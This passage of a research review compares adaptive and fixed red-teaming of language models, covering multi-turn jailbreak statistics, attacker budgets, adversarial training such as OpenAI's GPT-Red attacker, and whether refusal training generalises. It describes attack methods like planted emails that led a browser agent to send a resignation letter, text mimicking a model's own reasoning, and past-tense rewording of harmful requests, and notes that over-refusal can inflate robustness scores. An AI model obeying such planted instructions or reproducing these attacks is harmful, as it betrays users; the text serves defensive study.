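| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Scoring only the first attempt would have revealed almost nothing. The conference abstract gives slightly higher figures for 15 rounds, from 8.3% to 19.0%. Claude and GPT-5.4 swap ranks between rounds 10 and 15, but their difference is not statistically significant.

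The rise could come from having 15 attempts alone, so Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the responses won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers with 15 attempts but no memory of them won none. The control separates the effect of learning from that of repeated attempts, which the AgentDojo comparison couldn't do. The experiment is small, though, and two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defending model had approved code that the attacker had already repaired.

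An adaptive test can also show where a defence works. The researchers added one paragraph telling the defending model to trust the main document over later additions that contradict it. In two scenarios where the attacker claimed false authority, successes fell from 23 out of 90 to none. In another, where the attacker tried to extract a previous user's password, the count was 18 out of 45 both before and after. Nobody had to assume that a prompting defence is either useful or useless in general. (The attacker had only 15 rounds, so a longer search might still have found a way around the paragraph.)

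Saved attack sequences worked in 67% of replays against the model they had already beaten, but in only 12% against a different model. Gemini was the exception, since attacks found on GPT-5.4 worked on it 26 times out of 36. A benchmark made from one model's successful attacks may therefore make another model look much safer than it is against an attacker who starts from scratch.

### Why several turns don't make an attack adaptive

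Many testers now compare single-turn attacks, which have one prompt and one response, with multi-turn attacks, which span several exchanges. For Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, the largest recent comparison, Conley and Chang (2026) sent 2,006 single prompts to each of 15 closed models and ran 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total across the group.

| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success |
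|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |

The rankings change considerably between single-turn and multi-turn tests. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, which Cisco calls "the cleanest inversion", had almost the same single-turn rate as Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning off. In the multi-turn test, Nova 2 Lite was the hardest of the 15 models to attack and this version of Grok was the easiest.

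A ten-turn conversation is still a fixed attack if the tester saves the attacker's messages and sends them unchanged to every model, because nothing in it responds to the defence. An attack can also adapt without a conversation. In the 21-scenario benchmark, the attacker learns from each attempt, but the model has no memory of earlier ones.

Conversation can even help the defender. When Jain and colleagues let the defending model remember earlier rounds, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31% with the attacker's instructions unchanged, and to 15% with those instructions rewritten for a continuing conversation.

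Cisco's multi-turn attackers could change their messages in response to the model's replies, so the test was adaptive to that extent. The report doesn't describe a search for attacks that beat particular safeguards, and it covers models without the filters and system prompts that companies add to products.

Longer conversations also give an attacker more chances to succeed. *SEMA-Auto* (2026), a paper on an automated multi-turn attacker, argues that counting success at any of *N* turns is comparable to giving a single-turn attacker *N* attempts. If each response had an independent 5% chance of being harmful, a ten-turn conversation would have about a 40% chance of containing at least one harmful response, even if the attacker learned nothing along the way. The paper therefore scores only the final turn. This makes attackers easier to compare, but a user who gets dangerous instructions on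 the fourth turn still has them even if the final response is harmless.

The multi-turn attacks must differ from the single prompts in content as well as length, because their success rates were 26 to 35 percentage points lower for all three Nova models. If they had been the same prompts with further attempts added, success could only have risen. Conley and Chang describe their approach as comparative rather than causal. They chose many of the prompts for having worked well before, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. Cisco sells a product that protects AI systems and says the findings inform it.

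Studies that hold the attack constant find a smaller effect. In *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models* (2024), the same attacks succeeded 21.0% of the time when delivered in a single turn and 24.1% when spread over several. Results differed widely between models. For Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only over several turns, while for GPT-3.5 every attack that worked over several turns also worked in one.

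*APort Vault* (2026), which tests whether agents will make payments they shouldn't, found that the number of turns made little difference in all but one category of attack. Attacks in that category, which used forged structured data, succeeded once in 2,184 single-turn trials and 112 times in 2,183 multi-turn trials. The paper recommends reporting results by technique, because a few similar attacks can account for an entire average.

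Chang overstated the case in an interview for Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*, saying that single-turn scores describe "scenarios that attackers don't use". People do copy jailbreaks from forums, and a model that fails 34% of single prompts is unsafe even against users who don't adapt their attacks.

### What adaptive testing costs

The result of an adaptive test depends on the attacker as well as the defence. In the 21-scenario benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 2.9% of its battles with GPT-5.4 as the attacker and 14.3% with another copy of Claude. Attacking models sometimes refuse to write attacks, so a low success rate may partly reflect the attacker's safety training. Combining all three attackers produced about twice as many distinct successful attacks as the best one alone, though it took three times as many battles.

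Results from adaptive attacks are also hard to compare across defences. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack they thought most likely to work against each defence, and they used the same benchmarks as the original designers. They say their figures are "not necessarily comparable across defenses". Circuit Breakers' 100% on HarmBench and PIGuard's 71% on AgentDojo therefore don't show which is the better defence.

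Repeating an adaptive test is difficult because the search involves chance and companies update their models. Even saved attacks failed a third of the time when rerun against the model they had originally beaten. Results also depend on the scoring rules. When Jain and colleagues searched the whole output for forbidden text, the number of successful attacks rose from 108 to 152. Some of the extra cases reveal nothing new, because the model only repeated text that the attacker had supplied.

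If a defence survives, the tester learns only that this attacker failed. Nasr and colleagues accept that such an experiment cannot prove robustness and can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken". They also warn developers not to treat the attacks in their paper as a target. Once the code for an adaptive attack is public, a developer can tune a defence against it, as image researchers once did with one-step attacks. The next tester then has to change the attack again, which takes skilled people and time. Nasr and colleagues suggest that designers spend some time trying to break their own defences by hand, since designers are often best placed to know the weak points.

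### How much should the attacker be able to spend?

Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a large amount of computing power. They want to find out whether a defence works, and they leave measuring the resources needed to break it for later research. In cryptography, a defence can rely on the attacker having limited computing power if breaking it would take more than current technology can deliver. They don't think a defence meets that standard if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in 24 hours.

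FAR.AI's leaderboard takes nearly the opposite approach and reports the attacker's expected cost as a result in itself. This is useful because few attackers have unlimited money, and many will give up or switch to a weaker product once an attack becomes expensive. A defence that raises the cost from $50 to $10,000 fails by the cryptographers' standard but would still stop most people.

For most of the 12 defences, the choice of assumption makes little difference. On AgentDojo, the search needed a median of 13 to 110 queries to find its first successful attack, depending on the model and the defence, and it usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. Those medians exclude scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so the average number of queries is higher, but an attacker limited to a small number of queries could still have broken most of these systems.

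Attackers may find information harder to obtain than computing power. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score after every attempt, which a commercial service has no reason to reveal. A company can also suspend an account that sends hundreds of suspicious requests. The study doesn't show how well the search would do under those conditions, but the search succeeded 76% of the time against MELON without knowledge of the defence, which suggests that secrecy alone offers limited protection.

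The budget matters more for GPT-5 Mini, where the search succeeded between 47% and 81% of the time. Nasr and colleagues believe running more searches in parallel would raise these rates, but they didn't try it. If they are right, the model's resistance mainly delays an attacker, which would help somewhat against a casual attacker but very little against a government.

One person can also pay for the search and publish the attack it finds, which everyone else can then use for free until the company blocks it. The 67% replay rate suggests that such an attack would often work again on the same model. A budget based on what one typical attacker can afford is therefore too low for a widely used product, and far too low where a single success could help someone build a weapon.

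Testers can report the success rate at several attack budgets, as Jain and colleagues did for 1 to 15 rounds, and let the buyer decide which attackers to worry about. Their rates were still rising at round 15, so the highest figure in the table is not an upper limit. An average battle took less than seven minutes, which suggests that testers would have time to let the attacker continue for longer.

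## The case for training on attacks at scale

A developer can imitate a published attack as easily as an attacker can, and can produce many more imitations. In Nasr and colleagues' tests, the defence stayed fixed while the attacker searched for a way past it. But a developer can run the same kind of search before release, train the model on whatever gets through, and repeat. On this view, training on attacks is a legitimate defence, and it becomes cheating only when the developer presents the score on those attacks as evidence of how well the model resists other attacks.

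The developer has several advantages. It can read its model's private reasoning, it has more computing power than most attackers, and nobody will suspend its account for sending suspicious requests. But an attacker needs only one style that works, while the developer has to deal with all of them. The strategy therefore depends on two assumptions. The developer's attacks must resemble those that outsiders will use, and the model must learn something more general than the examples it sees. (Small controlled studies have tested the second assumption by training on some styles and attacking with others.)

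### Learning from users' attacks

In 2024, public safety datasets contained few jailbreaks to train on. Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, looked for more in two large collections of real conversations with chatbots. They kept about 16,850 prompts that a moderation filter had flagged and that got a harmful response from a lightly safety-trained model. They read about 200 of these and listed 35 tactics, then had GPT-4 search all the prompts for those tactics and any new ones. They found 5,688 distinct tactics, compared with 510 in a well-known collection of 666 jailbreak templates. Users often combined several tactics, many of which were small devices such as a humorous tone or a content warning.

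A language model then rewrote harmful requests using two to seven randomly chosen tactics. The resulting dataset has 262,000 prompts with responses. About 83,000 of the prompts are disguised harmful requests, and 78,706 look like jailbreaks but ask for something harmless. The rest are plain requests, half of which are harmful.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 2 model on general data plus different parts of this dataset. The last column shows results on DAN, the older set of role-play jailbreaks.

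| Safety data added | Plain harmful requests that succeed | Disguised harmful requests that succeed | Disguised harmless requests refused | DAN attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 71.0% | 0.8% | 66.0% |
| Plain requests only | 1.9% | 57.5% | 1.2% | 43.7% |
| Disguised requests only | 20.8% | 2.5% | 2.8% | 16.0% |
| Harmful requests only | 5.7% | 0.2% | 54.4% | 36.7% |
| All four kinds | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% | 14.0% |

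Training models to refuse plain harmful requests helped only a little against disguised ones. The model trained only on harmful examples had the lowest attack success rate on disguised requests, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests that were disguised in similar ways. Adding harmless look-alikes to the training data nearly eliminated these refusals and raised attack success by only 1.5 percentage points.

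The test prompts in the third and fourth columns came from the same generator as the training data, so the 1.7% is a result for familiar tactics. The DAN figure of 14.0% is a better guide to other attacks. Jiang and colleagues also trained a model on older public safety data, which included DAN prompts. DAN attacks succeeded against that model 27.3% of the time, far below the 66.0% without safety data, but 67.7% of the disguised requests in the new dataset still worked.

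Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed adapting to new attacks after release. They doubted that anyone could soon build a model that resists every jailbreak, partly because image researchers had made so little progress on robustness in a decade. Under their proposal, a company would watch for successful jailbreaks, use a language model to write many variants of each, and update its defences. Their benchmark tests how well a defence learns from attacks by measuring its performance after the update.

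The benchmark uses six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and gradual multi-turn persuasion. The defender sees one or more successful examples of each. Llama 3.1 70B summarises how an example works and writes 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the imitations, and fine-tuning the filter that screens incoming prompts worked best. After a single example of each strategy, it reduced attack success by 99.6% on new attacks of the same kind and by 93.6% on unseen variants. Filters based on text patterns also did well on the familiar attacks, but their performance dropped more on the variants.

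The fine-tuned filter let through about 12% of attacks with only the original examples and about 1.3% with 1,000 imitations per strategy, averaged over both test sets. It blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before, but those prompts came from the same collection of conversations as the harmless training examples, which may have made them easier to recognise.

The unseen variants were versions of the same six strategies. One used a different code to hide the request, and another added more examples to a long prompt. The experiment shows that a defender can generalise from one example to its close relatives, but it doesn't test an unseen style. Peng and colleagues also assume that the company can recognise a harmful response after sending it. They accept that this is too late if a single response could cause great harm.

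### OpenAI's patch cycle for Atlas

Mining chat logs and reacting to observed jailbreaks both depend on someone else inventing the attack. OpenAI has tried to find attacks first. In December 2025, it announced a security update for Atlas, a browser with an AI agent that can click, type and read email on the user's behalf. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) reports that an internal attacking model led to the update by finding a new class of prompt injections.

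OpenAI trained the attacker by reinforcement learning. Before committing to an attack, it could send a draft to a simulator, which showed what the browser agent would do and the reasoning behind it. The attacker then revised the draft and tried again. OpenAI hides this reasoning from outsiders, so its attacker has better information than outside attackers do.

In one case, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, and the agent sent the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI says the attacker could also get the agent to carry out harmful tasks that took tens or even hundreds of steps.

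OpenAI then trained a new version of the agent on the attacks, prioritizing those it still failed against, and released it to all Atlas users. OpenAI also used the attacks to find where to improve the monitoring and the safety instructions around the model. When real attackers use a new technique, OpenAI can imitate it and put it through the same cycle. But the announcement contains no success rates from before or after the update, so outsiders can't judge how much this round helped. OpenAI compares prompt injection with online scams and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve it.

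### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

*GPT-Red* extends the method to many kinds of agent. The paper explains that datasets of human and real-world attacks are small, so models "can quickly overfit to the specific attack patterns" in them. A trained attacker can keep producing new examples, which should get harder as the defending models improve.

OpenAI built the training environments from ordinary tasks that it already used to train its agents, such as searching the web, handling email and calendars, calling software functions and writing code. It interrupted each task and let the attacker change one tool response or a small set of files. The attacker's goal might be to leak private data, run untrusted code or delete a directory. The attacker couldn't change files that a real outsider couldn't reach, such as the user's instructions to the agent. In some environments, the attack had to be an image,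 such as a scanned document or an advertisement on a web page.

Other environments involve what OpenAI calls direct prompt injection, in which the attacker uses a chat message to try to override higher-priority instructions. The system might tell the model to keep a PIN secret, and the attacker, writing as the user, tries to get it. These attacks fall outside the usual definition of prompt injection because no third party is involved. A smaller part of the training covered jailbreaks.

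A round of training has these steps:

1. The training program picks a task and a defending model.
2. The attacker receives a goal and a place to put its attack. It usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text in that place.
3. The attacker tries drafts on the defender, studies the responses and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker gets no reward for it.
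5. The defender continues the task with the attack in place.
6. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal. The defender earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.
7. The program updates both models to make rewarded behaviour more likely.

This resembles the min-max training of image classifiers, except that a language model searches for the attacks, and rules about what it may change replace the limit *ε*. But those rules don't define a set of attacks that anyone could search thoroughly.

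For jailbreaks, a judge scores how close the response comes to the most harmful possible answer. The checks reject prompts that already contain the harmful content and only ask for a translation or similar change. That deals with Rando and colleagues' example of a model repeating user-supplied harmful text. The checks can't remove every flaw in the scoring, and some attackers learned to exploit ambiguous rules in the direct-injection tasks so that a reasonable response counted as a violation.

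In a separate experiment, OpenAI gave two attackers the same number of queries. An attacker that could see its earlier attempts succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts, and its lead grew with the number of queries. A small control experiment by Jain and colleagues had suggested the same result.

The attacker also needs a variety of opponents. In early runs with one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks, so OpenAI used many defenders, including models robust to different kinds of attack. When it trained an attacker against nine fixed models, the attacks that worked on one model didn't always work on the other eight, which suggests that the attacker had learned to look for each model's particular weaknesses.

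It also helps if the defenders keep learning. In one run, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose as it found a strategy and dropped as the defender learned to resist it. The attacks progressed from simple attempts to override the instructions to more elaborate ones. Attackers trained against a fixed defender became good at beating it but did worse against others. OpenAI also compared defenders trained in different ways. Those that faced a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust, ahead of those that faced an ordinary language model prompted to attack, even when that model could test its drafts.

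The final version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models. Its training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for recent GPT-5 models. OpenAI calls this the largest documented safety training run, although it doesn't say how much computing power it used. Few academic groups or smaller companies could afford to repeat it.

GPT-Red then generated prompt injections for training GPT-5.6. OpenAI had used earlier versions of the attacker the same way since GPT-5.2, according to the paper, or GPT-5.3, according to the announcement.

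OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private so that malicious users don't get the abilities it deliberately trained into the model, according to the announcement of *GPT-Red*. The reason is strong, because GPT-Red can break nearly every OpenAI model up to GPT-5.5, and many of its attacks might work on other companies' products. But keeping GPT-Red private also means that outsiders can't run it on new models the way image researchers run AutoAttack, and must rely on OpenAI's account of the results.

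### GPT-Red compared with human attackers

OpenAI tested GPT-Red on an internal copy of the prompt-injection competition that Dziemian and colleagues described. The target was GPT-5.1, and the scenarios differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack in 84% of them, compared with 13% for human participants.

Some of this difference comes from being able to experiment. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the human participants when it wrote a single attack without access to the target. It did much better once it could test its drafts on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red, with the same access, did better still. The paper cautions that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't generate.

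GPT-Red also succeeded outside the competition scenarios. It got the vending-machine agent to change a price, order an expensive item and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. In ten tests of whether a coding agent would leak data, GPT-Red and an untrained GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easier cases, but only GPT-Red kept making progress on the harder ones.

### What OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 measure

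A good result on unfamiliar tests can mean several things. Let *p*(*a*, *e*, *d*) be the success rate of attacker *a* in environment *e* against defending model *d*. Testers can hold out any of the three, keeping it out of training and using it only in the test.

- A held-out environment shows whether skill at attack or defence carries over to new tasks.
- A held-out target shows whether an attacker can break models it didn't train against.
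- A held-out attacker shows whether a defender can resist attacks from a source it didn't train against.

The 84% result is for a held-out environment. GPT-5.1 was probably a held-out target too, because the paper lists earlier models up to GPT-5.2 as held out. The result is therefore good evidence that GPT-Red can attack unfamiliar systems. But the most useful figure for someone using GPT-5.6 would be *p*(new attacker, new environment, GPT-5.6), with an attacker that can adapt to the model.

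OpenAI's main tests of GPT-5.6 differ in who attacked and whether the attacker could adapt. The table combines figures from the paper, the announcement and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), which reports an August update to the safety results.

| Test | Attacker | Could it adapt to GPT-5.6? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong attacks, datasets and coding tasks held out of training | OpenAI's automated attackers | No | 11% to just under 50% |
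| Imitations of the model's own reasoning | An earlier OpenAI attacker | No | 4.1% |
| OpenAI's hardest direct-injection tasks | GPT-Red | Yes | 0.05% |
| Competition scenarios with planted text | GPT-Red | Yes | 3.77% |
| Saved attacks from the competition | People | No | 0%, after OpenAI corrected one scoring error |

The first row has the highest rates because OpenAI chose difficult attacks. It ranked one set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they had succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also held out one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, and all of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks, depending on the test. These results are evidence that it learned beyond its training examples, though many strong attacks still work.

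The second row is OpenAI's clearest example of a repaired weakness. An early version of GPT-Red found that a model could mistake planted text for its own earlier reasoning and act on it. These attacks succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 and, according to the announcement, less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Other researchers independently discovered the same style of attack at about the same time, which supports OpenAI's claim that its attacker can anticipate some of the attacks outsiders will invent.

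GPT-5.6's failure rate of 0.05%, or one in 2,000, applies to direct injections from the attacker that supplied its training data. Planted text, the greater danger for agents, succeeded far more often. TechRepublic also gives rates of 3.32% for GPT-5.6 Terra and 2.94% for GPT-5.6 Luna, two other versions of the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* notes that at a rate near 3.8%, a sizable number of attacks still succeed over hundreds or thousands of attempts. But OpenAI's test gave GPT-Red more access than an ordinary attacker would have and left out the safeguards around the model.

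Several of OpenAI's other prompt-injection benchmarks are saturated. According to the announcement, GPT-5.6 Sol scores above 97% on several that involve developer tools and browsing. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report on the August versions of the model, Sol resisted every known attack on connected services such as email, but GPT-5.3 Instant had already resisted 99.8% of them. On the hardest direct-injection benchmark, which still had room for improvement, OpenAI reports one-sixth as many failures as for its best model four months earlier.

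OpenAI therefore tested GPT-5.6 thoroughly in held-out environments, but tested it against held-out attackers only by replaying saved attacks. People wrote these attacks before GPT-5.6 existed, for the competition and for Tensor Trust, an online game in which players try to get past each other's defences. Jain and colleagues found that saved attacks often fail on a new model, so these results are weak evidence of what the same people could do if they attacked GPT-5.6 directly. GPT-Red was the attacker in every test where the attacker could adapt.

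### Tests by outsiders

Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), an outside comparison published in the same month as GPT-Red, gives much less favourable results. It reports the chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts on a benchmark of planted instructions.

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
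| Muse Spark | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol was hardly better than GPT-5.5 on this benchmark, whereas OpenAI's own tests had shown steady improvement from each model to the next. GPT-Red's attacks may differ from the benchmark's, in which case training on them would help less. OpenAI had also trained GPT-5.5 against an earlier version of the attacker, so any benefit may have come before GPT-5.6. Differences in the models' settings could also matter.

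The figures probably come from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI and makes the model that came first. If so, they are independent of OpenAI, but Anthropic had an interest in the result. The post doesn't show whether the attacks could adapt to each model. Even so, the comparison is a reason not to assume that resistance to GPT-Red carries over to other attackers.

GPT-5.6 Sol does better on FAR.AI's leaderboard. But the leaderboard tested jailbreaks, which *GPT-Red* lists among the areas where its attacker had less training, and it left out attacks found by searching against a live target. Neither test had an independent attacker do to GPT-5.6 what GPT-Red did to GPT-5.1.

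OpenAI has continued the cycle with GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that they no longer worked, then attacked the model again with its newest internal attackers. It reports that Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol and that outside testers took part in the jailbreak testing.

### Does the model simply refuse more?

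A developer can lower attack success by making a model refuse more often, as Jiang and colleagues did by accident when they trained only on harmful examples. OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement of *GPT-Red* that a model "that does less is naturally harder to attack". It says it checked for this with tests of general ability and tasks designed to detect over-refusal. It found no loss of normal capabilities and concluded that the model had become better at resisting malicious instructions.

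The training method makes this plausible. The defender was rewarded for completing the user's task as well as for resisting the attack, so it gained little by abandoning the task whenever a web page looked suspicious. But OpenAI didn't include the over-refusal scores in the announcement, and the result depends on which harmless cases it tested. One way to check for over-refusal is to put harmless requests in jailbreak wrappers. Agents need a further test, because users sometimes want them to follow instructions in a document or email. An agent that learned to ignore all such instructions would do well on a prompt-injection benchmark but fail those users.

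OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to harmful requests than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer requests unnecessarily. It tested this on challenging requests from real use and from human red-teamers, which is a broader check than using GPT-Red's attacks alone. As before, OpenAI measured the results itself.

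## Does training on one attack style protect against others?

Developers who train a model on attacks hope it will also resist attacks it has never seen. OpenAI expects some protection to carry over, while Nasr and colleagues broke several trained defences using well-known attack styles. Much of this disagreement arises because researchers use "unseen" both for a new request in a familiar attack style and for an attack that looks nothing like the training data.

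### New requests, new wording and new styles

A jailbreak prompt has a harmful request, an attack style and specific wording around the request. If a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests inside role-play stories, for example, a tester can then change any of these three parts.

| What is new in the test | Example | What a good result shows |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The same story around a request about a different crime | The model did not just memorise the training requests |
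| The wording | A story with other characters and another setting | The model did not just memorise the text of the wrapper |
| The style | A request in a cipher, with no story | Protection extends beyond role-play |

Success in one row of the table is not evidence of success in the next. A model that refuses everything inside one famous story will do well on new requests that use that story, but it may fail when the story is new. A model that refuses all role-play will also do well on new stories, but it may still answer the same request in a cipher. Peng and colleagues' "unseen" variants, for example, mainly tested new wording within six familiar strategies.

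A fair test of a new attack style also needs an attack that worked on the model before training, because otherwise a low success rate afterwards isn't evidence that the training helped. Researchers should report results for each style separately and check whether the trained model refuses harmless requests.

It is also hard to know which attack styles are new to a model, because most experiments start from a model that a company has already trained for safety on unpublished data. Researchers can keep a style out of their own training, but they usually can't tell whether the company used it.

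### A model trained against one optimised attack

In 2024, as part of their work on HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model against GCG, a method that searches for gibberish suffixes. GCG took about 20 minutes on a single processor to produce one attack on a small model, so building new attacks from scratch at every training step was impractical.

They instead kept a pool of 180 attack prompts and went on improving them as the model changed. At each step, the program picked eight prompts, ran five more rounds of GCG on each against the current model, and then updated the model's weights. Every 50 steps it reset a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. The training used two losses for each attack prompt *x*:

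away loss = −log(1 − *f*(*t* | *x*))

toward loss = −log *f*(*r* | *x*)

Here *f*(*t* | *x*) is the probability that the model produces the attacker's target phrase *t* (an agreement to help), and *f*(*r* | *x*) is the probability that it produces a standard refusal *r*. Minimising the losses makes the target phrase less likely and the refusal more likely. Another loss on ordinary conversations helped preserve the model's general ability.

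After 500 steps, GCG succeeded against the adversarially trained model 5.9% of the time, compared with 30.2% for Llama 2 13B Chat, the next most robust model against this kind of attack. The adversarially trained model also did better against every other attack in the test than Zephyr 7B, a similar model without that training.

However, protection improved less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, whose prompts are fluent, and Stochastic Few-Shot, in which a language model writes new prompts from earlier examples. A lack of fresh training prompts doesn't explain the difference, because GCG supplied new wording throughout.

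Mazeika and colleagues concluded that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack to get general robustness. Their model still had the third-lowest average attack success rate of all the models they tested, so anyone looking only at the average would have missed the problem.

### A change of tense

A model can also fail when an attacker makes a much smaller change. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Andriushchenko and Flammarion rewrote harmful requests as questions about the past. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests. When the attacker could try 20 past-tense versions of each request, at least one version succeeded for 88% of them. Some of that increase comes from the extra attempts, but a model that had learned to refuse what was being asked, whatever the tense, should have resisted the attack on most requests.

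Rewording requests as questions about the future worked less well than putting them in the past tense, so the weakness was specific to one kind of rewording. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on data that included refusals of past-tense requests, which largely fixed the weakness. Too high a proportion of refusals in the data made the model refuse harmless requests too.

These results are for models from 2024 and may not hold for current ones. The fix was also easy because the researchers already knew which change to train on. The results don't show whether the same fine-tuning would have helped against a different simple rewording.

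### New goals with the same attacks

Xu and colleagues wanted to know whether newer models score well on HarmBench only because their developers trained on it. They fine-tuned two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on HarmBench. They ran 13 attacks on each model, once with HarmBench's harmful goals and once with a new set of goals filtered to differ from HarmBench in wording and meaning.

| Models | Average attack success, HarmBench goals | Average attack success, new goals |
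|---|---|---|
| Two older models, before fine-tuning | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same models, after fine-tuning | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| Two newer models, o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

In the paper, fine-tuning reduced attack success by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and 26.1 points on the new goals, a relative drop of a little under half on both sets.

The paper also gives figures of 40.2% and 36.0% for the newer models. These are percentage points too, but they measure the gap between the newer and older models before fine-tuning, not how much any model gained from training.

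Xu and colleagues conclude that exposure to HarmBench can't explain all of the newer models' robustness. This is reasonable for exposure to the harmful goals, because the newer models kept most of their advantage when the goals changed. But both tests used the same 13 attacks, so the newer models' developers may have trained on those styles. Newer models also aren't always robust, since DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B had attack success rates of up to about 63%.

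In the published results, the figures for the fine-tuned Qwen model on the new goals are identical in all 13 rows to those for the fine-tuned Mistral model on HarmBench. One column was probably copied from the other by mistake, so both the 27.9 and the 26.1 are uncertain.

The other two columns don't have this problem. Attack success fell by 20 percentage points for Qwen on HarmBench and by 18 for Mistral on the new goals. (A second table in the paper has a different starting value for one attack, which would make the Mistral figure 22.) So fine-tuning probably helped with new goals, but these figures come from different models and can't show how much of the benefit carried over.

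The results for individual attacks vary far more than the averages suggest. The table uses only the two unaffected columns.

| Attack | Qwen on HarmBench goals, before and after | Mistral on new goals, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPTFuzzer | 87.5% → 6% | 62% → 10% |
| BON | 20% → 4% | 48% → 2% |
| PAP | 75% → 42% | 70% → 32% |
| CipherChat | 14% → 38% | 46% → 0% |
| CodeAttacker | 56% → 18% | 38% → 46% |
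| LLM-Adaptive | 96% → 72% | 94% → 92% |
| ReNeLLM | 82% → 62% | 86% → 84% |
| PAIR | 51% → 50% | 56% → 52% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 52% → 64% | 88% → 84% |

GPTFuzzer, a template attack, almost stopped working on both models. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, which use a language model to write their prompts, worked about as well as before. The 18-point average on the new goals combines a few attacks that almost stopped working with several whose results hardly changed.

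Xu and colleagues don't specify whether the fine-tuning data contained plain requests or requests inside jailbreak wrappers. If the requests were plain, the fine-tuning included none of the 13 attacks, and the table is some evidence about whether protection carries over to new styles. If the data included wrappers from these attacks, the model had already been trained on those styles and only the requests were new. The experiment is therefore better evidence about protection against new requests than against new styles.

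### New requests in the same role-play format

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one. In the 2025 work on this method, researchers collected the model's refusals once and then fine-tuned the model to repeat them. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* that training on fixed responses encourages the model to memorise the surface form of the training prompts.

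Their alternative uses two copies of the same model. The student copy receives the jailbreak *x̃* and writes a response. The teacher copy, which never changes, receives the plain request *x* and scores each token of the student's response. For the token *y*ₜ at position *t*, the score is:

*δ*ₜ = log *π*_student(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, *x̃*) − log *π*_teacher(*y*ₜ | earlier tokens, *x*)

The value is high when the student gives a token a much higher probability than the teacher does. If the student starts to comply with the jailbreak, the teacher will usually give that response a low probability, because it would have refused the plain request. Training reduces this difference. The student writes new responses at every step, so the training is always based on its current behaviour.

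Han and colleagues trained three small models on 100 HarmBench requests, each in a role-play or scenario jailbreak made with PAIR, then tested the models on 100 other HarmBench requests in the same format. They also trained a separate attacking model against each defended model, using 15 of the test requests, and measured its success on 83 others. The attacker had up to 40 attempts per request, in eight sessions of five rounds.

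| Model and test | No consistency training | Training on fixed refusals | Training on the model's own responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, saved attacks | 31.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, saved attacks | 37.8% | 4.1% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, saved attacks | 36.2% | 0% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, adaptive attacker | 95% | 16.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, adaptive attacker | 100% | 12.0% | 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b, adaptive attacker | 94% | 0% | 0% |

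Both methods worked almost perfectly on saved attacks, and only the adaptive attacker separated them. (Elsewhere in the paper, the adaptive figures for the two Qwen models with fixed refusals are about 12% and 4%, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.)

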